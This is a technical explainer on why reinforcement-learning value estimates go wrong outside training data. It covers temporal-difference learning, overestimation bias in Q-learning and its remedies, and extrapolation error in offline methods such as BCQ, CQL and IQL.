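# Unreliability of learned value estimates outside the training distribution

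## What a value estimate is and how its error is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many agents have one learned part that picks actions and another that predicts how much reward is still to come. These predictions are called value estimates. Training uses them to judge which actions to make more likely, and engineers and outside observers read them as forecasts of how well the agent will do. The estimates are often good in situations like those the agent trained on, but in unfamiliar situations they can be badly wrong, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone.

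### States, returns and values

At each step the agent is in some state (a board position, the joint angles of a robot, the text of a conversation so far). It takes an action, receives a reward, which is a single number, and lands in a next state. The dynamics of the environment determine how likely each next state is. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and it may involve chance. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma (γ) per step:

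G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of γ in a short row of cells with a goal worth 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the step onto the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every action in every cell is worth 1, since the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the agent can't use the values to choose a direction. With γ = 0.9, a shorter route is worth more than a longer one.

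The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy. The value of an action, q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Lower-case letters here stand for true values, capital V and Q for a trained model's estimates of them. Since the return from one step is the next reward plus γ times the return from the step after, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

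v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state s′, where E averages over the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The version for actions is q(s,a) = E[r + γq(s′,a′)], where a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. For the best possible policy, a maximum over next actions replaces the average over them.

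If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and γ is 1, the value of a state is simply the probability of succeeding from there. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point this out for agents built on language models in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*.

### Learning from outcomes or from later estimates

Rewards arrive from the environment, but values do not, and the agent has to infer them. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing the two at the head of a list of practical pitfalls. There are two basic ways to make the inference. A Monte Carlo method plays on to the end and moves the estimate towards the return that it observed:

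V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

where α is a step size. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the estimate after a single step, towards a target that contains another estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, and training towards this kind of target is called bootstrapping. Its practical advantage, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, is that the TD target is available immediately, while the Monte Carlo target requires a whole episode.

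The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. Twenty minutes after setting out, the driver leaves the highway and expects 15 more minutes on the road. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The trip takes 43 minutes, so 23 minutes remained at the highway exit. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the trip ends and finds an error of 8 minutes in the exit estimate. A TD learner corrects that estimate while the driver is still behind the truck. It adds the 10 minutes driven since the exit to the 10 still expected and gets 20, an error of 5 minutes. The other 3 minutes appear at the next stage, when the driver turns into the home street and revises the forecast again. If the estimates stay fixed during the trip, the discounted TD errors add up to the Monte Carlo error.

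Monte Carlo returns vary widely because each one sums the results of many chance events, but on average they are correct for the policy that produced them. TD targets vary less but include any error in V(s′). *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows how this error accumulates. If every update leaves a small residual, the learned value equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of future residuals. With γ = 0.99, a residual of −0.01 on every step raises the estimate by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Many methods compromise between Monte Carlo returns and TD targets by counting several real rewards before they bootstrap.

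A table with one entry per state works only for small problems. Camera images, Go positions and paragraphs of text are so numerous that an agent hardly ever meets the same one twice, so the estimate has to come from a function, nowadays usually a neural network, with far fewer adjustable weights than there are states. Changing a weight to fit one state changes the estimates for many others. Without this generalization the agent could learn nothing about a new state, but it also means that some estimates have no data of their own behind them. Training reduces the error on the states in the data, roughly in proportion to how often each occurs. A state that never occurs counts for nothing, and its estimate is whatever the fit to the other states happens to imply. (Combined with bootstrapping and off-policy data, function approximation can even make estimates grow without bound, a combination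 known as the deadly triad.)

### A corridor and its changes

An agent in a corridor earns 10 on entering the last cell, where the episode ends, and nothing anywhere else. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the policy walks straight to the end. The return is 10 from one step away. The Bellman equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 from two steps away and 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from three. If the learner uses a table and a step size of 1, Monte Carlo learning finds all three values after one walk. TD learning that starts from zeros needs three walks, because the reward's effect moves back only one cell per walk.

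If the reward is removed and the critic, the part of the agent that estimates value, is left unchanged, the true value of every cell drops to 0. The critic still outputs 10, 9 and 8.1, since no update has changed its weights. A step from the third cell to the second brings a reward of 0 and a next estimate of 9, and 0.9 × 9 is 8.1, so comparing neighbouring estimates reveals no error until the agent enters the last cell and receives no reward. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) defines the reward implied by any value function as V(s) minus γ times the expected next value, which is the reward under which the function would be exactly right. For the fixed critic, that implied reward is still 10 at the end of the corridor, so its outputs are the correct values for the original task.

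So a state has a value only under a particular policy and reward function, in an environment with particular dynamics, and an estimate can be wrong because any of these has changed. In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) sorts methods for improving generalization along similar lines, by whether they alter the rewards, the observed states, the transition probabilities or the policy. Korkmaz derives a test from each by running the trained policy under the same alteration. In the corridor, one can work out the effects of these changes by hand.

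A value estimate can be wrong in states the agent never visited during training. A straight line through the three training cells comes within 0.04 of their true values, 10, 9 and 8.1. In a longer corridor, the same line gives −3.3 at fifteen steps from the end, although the true value there is 2.3 and the corridor has no negative rewards. Estimates can also be wrong for actions the agent never took. If it never turned back during training, the data don't determine the estimate for turning back when it is one step from the end. The true value of that action is 8.1 if the agent then resumes its walk, but the network could output anything.

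If the policy changes so that the agent stands still on half of its turns, the true values fall from 10, 9 and 8.1 to about 9.1, 7.4 and 6.1, even though the cells and the reward are unchanged. The values fall by the same amount if the policy stays the same but the dynamics change, so that half of all steps fail on a slippery floor.

The least conspicuous change affects the link between features and reward. Suppose a green lamp hung over the last cell throughout training. The critic can then fit the data equally well using the distance to the end or the distance to the lamp. Moving the lamp to the entrance makes these distances differ, even though the layout, policy and reward stay the same. The lamp is a proxy, a feature that was correlated with reward in training. The actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions, can also come to depend on a proxy and walk competently to the lamp instead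 of the end, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

### Level, calibration and ranking

Critics are used mainly in training, but their outputs have other uses. In a household text game, Gao and colleagues used the critic to choose among four candidate actions by the value of the state each led to. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games, compared with 56.9% when the action was chosen by majority vote among the candidates. Van der Laan and Kallus mention clinicians who want the long-term outcome of a treatment rule, online platforms that forecast what a customer will be worth, and economists who study the effects of programmes. An observer may also make a value reading, which means taking a value estimate as evidence about an agent's prospects or goal. For example, if the estimate jumps whenever a coin comes into view, coins probably went with reward in training. How much an error matters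 depends on how the estimate is used.

An error of level, or bias, is the average gap between estimates and true values. Fujimoto and colleagues measured it on two simulated walking robots. They compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the agent's stored experience, and found that the estimates were clearly too high. To compare tasks with different reward scales, *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) divides the gap by the size of the average true value. Bias undermines decisions that depend on an amount, such as whether a treatment is worth its cost. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that relative values are enough for choosing between policies, but judging the cost and danger of deploying one requires an absolute value. Estimates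 can also be wrong when bias is zero, because errors cancel. A critic that assigned 8.1 to the nearest corridor cell, 9 to the middle one and 10 to the farthest would have no bias.

A model is calibrated if each number it predicts matches the average outcome in the cases that receive that prediction. For example, a model is calibrated at 0.8 if the agent goes on to succeed from 80% of the states to which the model assigns a success probability of 0.8. Long-run returns are often unavailable, so van der Laan and Kallus use a one-step version, in which the average of r + γV(s′) among states with the same estimate must match that estimate. They call this a minimal requirement that doesn't guarantee accuracy, since errors in individual states can average out within a group. A model that outputs the overall success rate for every state is calibrated against outcomes but can't distinguish promising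 states from hopeless ones. In the corridor without its reward, the one-step test detects the error only in the cell valued at 10. The cells valued at 9 and 8.1 pass, although their true values are also zero.

They also prove that the value error is at most the calibration error plus the error of the best predictor that uses only the original estimate, up to a factor that grows with the horizon and with the drift away from the data. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error, because adjusting the scale cannot restore a distinction between states that the original model failed to draw. Poor calibration does the most harm to decisions that depend on a threshold, such as a rule that a human takes over when the predicted chance of success falls below 20%.

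A ranking error places a worse state or action above a better one, which leads to worse choices. Adding 5 to the estimate for every action in a state doesn't change which action looks best, but adding 5 to a single bad action may make it look best. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), written with healthcare in mind, therefore requires only that scores correlate well with true performance when the aim is to pick a good policy. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines two common measures of ranking quality. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. Regret@k is the true value lost by keeping only the k policies with the highest estimates and then taking the best of those.

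A biased critic can misrank actions when their true values are close. In an analysis of critics for language agents, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) shows that if each score can be off by up to B, a critic can reverse the expected order of two actions whose true scores differ by 2B or less. Collecting more rollouts (played-out continuations) does not help, because they average away noise but not bias. In 195 pairs of candidate actions with different success rates, as measured by Gao and colleagues, the critic ordered 57% correctly. The median gap between its two values was 0.008. Accuracy was 53% in the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. Where one action had succeeded in all three test continuations and the other in none, the critic was right in 11 of 12 cases.

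### Obtaining the true value

Part of the shortfall from 100% in that experiment probably comes from noise in the continuations used to check the critic. An estimate from three continuations can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and its standard error is 0.29 when the action has an even chance of success. The critic may therefore have been right about some of the pairs it was marked wrong on.

The most general way to find a state's value is to restart from that state, follow the policy to the end of the episode, and average the returns over many repetitions. If the return is 0 or 1 with even odds, the standard error is 0.05 after 100 continuations and 0.005 after 10,000. With text, a language model can finish a half-written answer many times, and the share of correct endings estimates the value. The continuations must come from the policy being evaluated, including its randomness, and use the same discount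 and reward. The method also requires returning to the exact same state, which is possible with a simulator or a text prefix but not in a hospital ward. Cutting long episodes short adds further error. With γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 200 still carry about 13% of the total weight.

In small problems, values can be computed exactly. If every transition probability and reward is known, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy becomes a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, which Murphy solves by inverting a matrix. The values of the best possible policy can be found by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation with a maximum over actions to all states. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) obtains exact values this way for two small puzzles with 94 and 128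 reachable belief states, where a belief state summarizes what the agent can infer from its observations. For balancing a pole on a cart, it instead uses sampled returns, 30 for each sampled state and action in every round of fitting, and it bases its formal conclusions about calibration only on the two puzzles.

The values of positions in a small board game can also be computed, by working backwards from the finished positions, but these are values under perfect play, not under the agent's own policy. The agent may usually lose from a position that a perfect player would win, so a low estimate there can correctly predict the agent's results and still underestimate the position's value under perfect play.

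## Overestimation from maximizing over noisy estimates

The Bellman equation for the best possible policy takes a maximum over the next actions. A learner doesn't know the true values of those actions, so it has to take the maximum over its own estimates. The result is then too high on average, even if every single estimate is right on average. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning, does this at every update. It moves Q(s,a) towards the target

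r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Researchers had seen Q-learning fail with neural networks, even with networks that could represent good values, and Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a prime cause.

### Why the maximum comes out too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. In a quarter of cases, both estimates are −1, so the maximum is −1. In the other three quarters, at least one estimate is +1, so the maximum is +1. The expected maximum is therefore ¾ − ¼ = ½, although the true maximum is 0.

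The general argument is just as short. Let a* be the action that is truly best. The largest estimate can never be smaller than the estimate for a*, and the estimate for a* is on average equal to the true maximum:

E[max Q(s,a)] ≥ E[Q(s,a*)] = max q(s,a)

The left side is strictly larger whenever another action's estimate sometimes exceeds the estimate for a*. The errors may be correlated and follow any distribution.

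With ten actions of equal true value and independent, normally distributed errors of unit variance, the highest estimate is about 1.54 too high on average, compared with 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred. Thrun and Schwartz analyzed independent errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε. If all n actions are equally good, the Q-learning target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.82γε for ten actions. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action leads the others by more than 2ε, because no error can then push another estimate past it. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more overestimation in navigation, where many moves lead to places of about equal merit, than in board games, where few moves are good.

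### How backups carry the excess

Consider a long chain of states without rewards, so every true value is 0. Each state has ten actions that all lead to the next state, and γ is 0.9. If only the estimates in the last state contain errors, again with unit variance, the maximum there is 1.54 too high on average. Each step back multiplies this excess by γ, so it is 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 one step back, then 1.25 and 1.12, and 0.54 ten steps back.

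Usually the estimates have errors at every state. Each state then adds 1.54 to the discounted excess passed to it, so the excess grows from 1.54 to 2.92, 4.17 and 5.29 over the first four states. Although the chain never gives any reward, the excess levels off at 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4, or at 154 with γ = 0.99.

Much smaller errors can spoil a policy, because discounting makes the values of neighbouring states nearly equal when the goal is far away. Thrun and Schwartz considered a path of 60 steps to a goal worth 1, with five actions in each state. In their worst-case analysis, learning fails once ε exceeds about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor, even if the learner has the rest of the path right. In their simulated robot task, the best of six function approximators failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the weaker ones often produced values 10 or more above their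 targets, although the largest possible reward was 1.

### A lower bound, and a test on Atari games

The results so far assume random errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a bound that needs no probabilities at all. It applies to a state with m ≥ 2 actions, all with the same true optimal value V. The errors must sum to zero over the actions, and their mean square is C > 0. Then

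max Q(s,a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

If every error were below this bound, the sum of the positive errors would be limited, since at most m − 1 errors can be positive, and the negative errors would have to cancel that sum exactly. The squared errors would then add up to less than mC, which contradicts the definition of C. For ten actions and C = 1, the bound is ⅓, and it is reached when nine estimates are ⅓ too high and the tenth is 3 too low. The bound falls as actions are added only because it is the overestimate in this lopsided case. With typical random errors, the overestimate grows with the number of actions.

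Van Hasselt and colleagues also produced overestimation without any noise. They used ten actions that shared the same true value in each state, and fitted a polynomial for each action to exact values at a handful of states, leaving out different states for each action. The largest of the ten estimates exceeded the true value in almost every state. More flexible polynomials matched all their samples but were less accurate between them, and the overestimation increased. So a network that fits its training data perfectly can still overestimate values between training points.

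Their large test used DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a deep neural network estimates action values from the screen pixels of Atari 2600 games. The games were deterministic and the network was flexible, which should have favoured accurate estimates. At regular intervals during training, they averaged the agent's value estimates over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran the best policy it had learned and averaged the discounted returns from the states it visited. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so high that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates climbed. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

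### An actor that climbs its critic

A robot that can apply any torque to its joints has infinitely many actions, so an agent can't list them all and pick the one with the highest estimated value. Actor-critic methods instead adjust the actor in small steps that raise the critic's estimate. This also selects for errors, because an action can get a high estimate either because it is good or because the critic overestimates it.

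Fujimoto and colleagues proved this by comparing the updated actor with a hypothetical one that takes an equally small step up the true value function. The critic rates the updated actor at least as high as the hypothetical one, because the update followed the critic's gradient. But the hypothetical actor's true value is at least as high as the updated actor's. So if the critic doesn't underestimate the hypothetical actor on average, it must overestimate the updated one or, at best, get it right. One step may add little overestimation, but the actor then chooses the overrated action more often, and the critic bootstraps from that action's estimated value. This explains the overestimates on the two walking robots, where the agent never took an explicit maximum.

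### Separating the choice from the valuation

Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the best action and to judge its value. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* splits these two jobs between two tables, A and B. At each step the algorithm updates one table at random. To update A, it finds the action with the highest value in A but takes that action's value from B. The action may have the highest value in A only because of a chance error, but B learns from separate experience, so its estimate doesn't tend to share that error.

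The double estimate can be too low on average. B's estimate of the chosen action's value is unbiased, but A sometimes chooses an action that isn't the best. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and all estimates have independent normal errors of unit variance. A picks the better action 76% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, while the ordinary maximum averages 1.20 and the true maximum is 1. Van Hasselt proved that with unbiased, independent estimates, the double estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low whenever A can pick an inferior action. If all actions are equally good, it has no bias.

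With neural networks, it is hard to make the estimate used to choose an action independent of the one used to value it. Double DQN picks the action with the current network and values it with an older copy of the same network. When van Hasselt and colleagues tested it on Atari, its estimates were much closer to the achieved returns than DQN's. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, though some games got worse, such as Centipede, which fell from 63% to 21%. When Fujimoto and colleagues applied the same idea to actor-critic training, it hardly helped, because the actor changed so slowly that the current and older networks stayed almost identical. Using two separately trained critics reduced the overestimation but didn't remove it, since the critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's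 outputs.

Fujimoto and colleagues' own algorithm, TD3, therefore computes both critics' values for the next action and uses the smaller one in the target. This can't add overestimation beyond that of the usual target. It can easily cause underestimation, because the smaller of two unbiased estimates with independent unit-variance normal errors is on average 0.56 too low. They preferred underestimation because, they argued, the actor avoids underrated actions, so the error doesn't spread through the policy. Later work has treated the underestimation as a fault. For example, *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) modifies TD3 to reduce it.

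Maxmin Q-learning turns the size of the correction into a setting. It keeps N estimates of every action's value, takes the smallest for each action, and then takes the maximum over actions. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, calculated the bias for M equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ:

bias = γτ(1 − 2t), where t is the product of i/(i + 1/N) for i = 1, …, M

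With N = 1 the formula reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's result, and as N grows the bias approaches −γτ. For ten actions, the bias is 0.82γτ with one estimate, 0.46γτ with two, 0.19γτ with three, almost zero with four, and −0.40γτ with eight. But in a state with only two equally good actions, four estimates give a bias of −0.42γτ, so no single N can remove the bias everywhere if the number of good actions varies from state to state.

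The bias sometimes helps. Lan and colleagues built a task with two choices at the start. One ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the other leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards averaged +0.1, overestimation drew the agent towards them, so Q-learning found the right policy fastest, while Double Q-learning settled on the wrong one. When the noisy rewards averaged −0.1, Double Q-learning found the right policy fastest.

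### Noise and the number of actions

In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) used 57 Atari games to compare Double DQN with two versions that train two value functions, each using the other's values in its targets. Double DQN still overestimated the most. The version with two outputs on a shared network overestimated slightly less, while the one with two fully separate networks mostly underestimated. Both new versions scored better overall than Double DQN, but Nagarajan and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the lower bias caused the better scores. When they doubled the rate of updates, the separate networks' estimates diverged downwards in one game.

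More data reduces the noise, and with it the bias, but slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, analysed a state with k actions whose rewards have the same mean and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. After N samples of each action, the estimate one step earlier is too high by at least

γσ√(ln k) / √(πN ln 2)

Halving this bound takes four times as much data. The number of actions matters less than the noise because the bound depends only on its logarithm, but that number can become very large when several agents act together. Three agents with ten actions each have 1,000 joint actions, and the expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal errors is 3.24, about twice the figure for ten. *QSIM* (2026) gives an upper bound on the bias that grows with the square root of the number of agents. Lee's *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*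 (2026) proves separate upper bounds on the positive and negative errors of Q-learning, with a tighter bound for the negative errors. This is consistent with overestimation from maximizing but is only indirect evidence for it, because the errors in individual runs need not show the same pattern as the upper bounds.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured the bias in a task with one state and up to 80 actions. Every action returns to the same state and pays a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the true value is 0. With γ = 0.95, the highest learned values were as follows:

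| Algorithm | 20 actions | 40 actions | 60 actions | 80 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 24.6 | 32.8 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| Double Q-learning | −27.4 | −40.2 | −48.9 | −53.5 |
| Maxmin, two estimates | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 12.2 |

These numbers are large because the state bootstraps from itself, which multiplies the excess of a single update by up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The errors also grew in proportion to the noise. With 40 actions, raising the standard deviation of the rewards from 5 to 20 changed Q-learning's error from 16.3 to 65.3 and Double Q-learning's from −20.4 to −80.3.

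The Double Q-learning row shows a bias even though all the actions are equally good, a case where van Hasselt's result predicts none. A likely explanation is that the agent chose which actions to try. An action with a few unlucky early rewards gets few further trials and keeps its low estimate, which violates the result's assumption that the estimates are unbiased.

Li and colleagues propose a compromise that selects the K best actions from one table, then takes the other table's maximum over those actions. K = 1 is Double Q-learning, and including all actions brings back the overestimation. K = 6 gave −0.6 with 80 actions but 8.1 with 40, so K needs tuning too.

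Döring and colleagues instead vary the correction by action. Their method, ADDQ, learns a distribution of returns for each action and uses its spread as a sign of noise. The target gives more weight to Double Q-learning when an action's spread is large compared with those of the other actions in the state, and more to Q-learning when it is small. ADDQ was more reliable than either method on ten Atari games, but performed much worse on simulated robots than taking the minimum of two critics.

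### Reading a biased estimate

Overestimation can change the ranking of actions when it affects some more than others, as in Van Hasselt's roulette experiment. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, one version of Q-learning valued all the bets between $22.63 and $22.67. This excess was almost uniform among the bets, so it barely affected their order. But walking away always pays $0, so its value had no noise to maximize over. The algorithm therefore ranked walking away last, more than $22 below every bet, although it was the best action.

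Maximizing over noisy estimates also biases comparisons between states. If errors have unit variance, a state with ten equally good actions appears about 1 point better than a state with two (an overestimate of 1.54 against 0.56), even if their true values are identical. An observer who sees the estimate jump as the agent enters a junction could mistake the effect of having more actions for a higher expected reward. The bias is greatest where the estimates are noisiest, which tends to be where training data were sparse, and the error can be even larger for actions absent from the data.

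An agent can also perform well with inaccurate value estimates. In a small grid world, van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, although its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to the true value of 0.36. Interpreting an estimate also requires knowing how the critic was trained. Noise raises Q-learning's estimates but lowers those of a critic trained on the minimum of two critics' estimates. A low value from such a critic in a rarely visited state may therefore mean that the expected return is low, or only that the two critics' estimates differed there.

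## Extrapolation error when learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on recorded experience, such as treatment records or the stored play of an earlier agent. This suits fields like medicine and driving, where trial and error can do harm. It can also improve on imitation, because the agent can use value estimates to pick out the better decisions in a record of mixed quality and combine parts of different episodes. But the agent must estimate values for actions the record doesn't contain, and these estimates can be badly wrong even when the recorded rewards have no noise.

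### How a guess becomes a training target

The Q-learning target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′). The reward r and the next state s′ come from the dataset, but the maximum is taken over every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. If the network's estimate for one of those actions is the largest, it enters the target, and the network trains towards its own estimate as if it were an observation.

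Suppose state A leads to B and B leads to C, both without reward. In C, going left gives a reward of 1, going right gives 0, and either action ends the episode. The dataset contains many moves to the left in C and none to the right. With γ = 0.9, the best policy's values are 1 in C, 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A. If the network happens to estimate the value of going right as 5, the maximum in C is 5, so the estimate becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in B and 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 in A. The resulting policy goes right and gets no reward, so its true value is 0 in all three states. The training loss is still zero, because the estimates fit every recorded transition exactly.

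A guess of −5 would have done no harm, because the maximum would not have selected it. The maximum also selects upward errors when estimates are noisy, but here more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the problem, since a million more moves to the left would still leave the value of going right undetermined.

An agent that can act in its environment soon discovers the mistake. It goes right, receives 0 and lowers its estimate. With a step size of ½, the estimate falls from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63, so after three tries the agent prefers left, and the correction then passes back to B and A. Such optimism can even be useful, since it leads the agent to try actions it knows little about. An offline agent never goes right during training, so the reward of 0 never enters its data. Further training can change the estimate only through weights that the network also uses for other actions, and it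 may raise the estimate further.

### Three causes and a formula

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named this problem extrapolation error and gave three causes. The first is absent data. If the dataset has nothing close to the action in the target, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. The second is model bias. When transitions are random, their frequencies in a finite dataset differ from the true probabilities, so the learner in effect trains on a slightly different environment. The third is training mismatch. The network fits the dataset's common transitions most closely, and these may be rare under the policy being evaluated.

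For problems small enough for a table, they derived the error exactly. Let ε(s,a) be the true value minus the value learned from the dataset, so that a negative ε means overestimation. Then

ε(s,a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] × [r + γQ_B(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′) ε(s′)

Both sums run over the possible next states s′. Here p(s′) is the true probability of reaching s′, p_B(s′) is its frequency in the dataset, and Q_B(s′) and ε(s′) are averages over the actions the policy takes in s′. The first sum is the error that arises at this step, and the second is the error carried back from later steps.

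The formula treats an action with no data as if the learner had seen it lead to an artificial final state whose reward is the initial guess. Going right in C therefore has an error of (0 − 1) × 5 = −5. The data describe the moves from A and B correctly, so the first sum is zero there, and the inherited errors are −4.5 and −4.05. Model bias also enters through the first sum. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains a single try, which gave 10. The learned value is 10 and the true value is 1, so the error is (0.1 − 1) × 10 = −9. The formula has no term for training mismatch, since a table stores each value separately.

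Extrapolation error is zero under every possible reward function only if the transition probabilities in the dataset match the environment's for every state-action pair the policy visits. If transitions are random, matching them may require infinite data. In a deterministic environment, one example of each transition is enough, so a learner can compute a policy's value exactly if the dataset contains every state-action pair the policy visits.

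### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested neural networks on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions that can in principle learn from data collected by any policy. In each experiment, they trained an agent without letting it control the robot and compared its value estimates with Monte Carlo returns from its own policy.

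In the "final buffer" experiment, one DDPG agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions to produce varied data. A second agent then learned from all the data the first had stored. The second agent's value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed significantly worse than the first.

The "concurrent" experiment ruled out most of the obvious explanations for this gap. Two agents used the same algorithm and learned side by side from the same growing store of experience, but only one of them acted, with less noise, to collect it. The watching agent did much worse in every trial, and its estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. Poor data can't explain the difference, because the data were good enough for the agent that collected them. When the acting agent overrated an action, it was likely to try it and add the result to the store. The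 watching agent had no way to test a different action that it overrated.

In the "imitation" experiment, the dataset was a million transitions from a trained expert. The agent soon began to choose actions that the expert didn't take, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. An expert's record is good to copy but contains few mistakes, so an agent can learn little from it about how bad a wrong action is. An experiment by Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, supports this explanation. They replaced a quarter of an expert's decisions in a three-dimensional game with random ones. Copying then worked much worse, while the offline reinforcement learning methods either improved or did about as well as before.

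Gulcehre and colleagues also tested whether Double DQN, which reduces overestimation from noise, prevents overestimation when learning from a fixed dataset. On nine Atari games it still overestimated severely, and the error grew as the dataset got smaller. Their own method, like the older algorithm SARSA, updates its estimates using the next action recorded in the data instead of a maximum over actions, so it learns the value of the policy that collected the data. It takes a maximum only when the agent acts after training. This greatly reduced the overestimation at every dataset size. Their error measure counted only overestimates, so it would not have detected new estimates that were too low.

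### What the remedies do to the estimate

The most direct remedy is to keep unfamiliar actions out of the maximum, as Fujimoto and colleagues did with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative network learns which actions are typical of the dataset in each state and proposes several of them. A second network can adjust each proposal slightly, and BCQ chooses the one with the highest estimated value from the critic. BCQ amounts to imitation with a single proposal and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited proposals and adjustments. In the example, BCQ would propose only going left in C, and the values in B and A would be correct. BCQ matched or outperformed the data-collecting policy in all their tasks, and its value estimates were stable. It did much better than the demonstrator on a dataset from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise in its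 other actions.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves all actions available but changes their values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the training loss:

α × (average Q of the learned policy's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions)

Minimizing the penalty lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions common in the data. When the estimates are stored in a table, each update subtracts α(π/b − 1) from the usual target, where π is the action's probability under the learned policy and b is its share of the data. If α = 0.1 and an action makes up 10% of the data but the policy chooses it 90% of the time, its value falls by 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 0.8, while the value of the only alternative rises by 0.09. The policy's average value in that state falls by 0.71, and bootstrapping adds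 up such reductions over later states. If the reduction were the same in every state and the discount factor γ were 0.9, the total would be 7.1.

Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the average estimate under the policy is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, particularly if the action is common in the data. The proofs also assume that every action appears in the data. In a table, the penalty would lower the value of an absent action without limit, so with a neural network the value depends on how the network generalizes.

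Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never uses the value of an unrecorded action in training. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) fit V(s) to the values of the recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error. Errors get weight τ when the action's value is above V(s) and 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average of these values, and as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action. The critic is then trained towards r + γV(s′). The actor learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose value exceeds V(s).

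IQL's estimate V(s) depends on how often the data contain the good action. Suppose a state has two recorded actions, worth 1 and 0, and τ is 0.9. If they are equally common, V(s) is 0.9. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the data, V(s) is 0.5, although an agent that always chose it would still earn 1. IQL also never trains on unrecorded actions, so any value the finished critic gives for one has not been tested or corrected.

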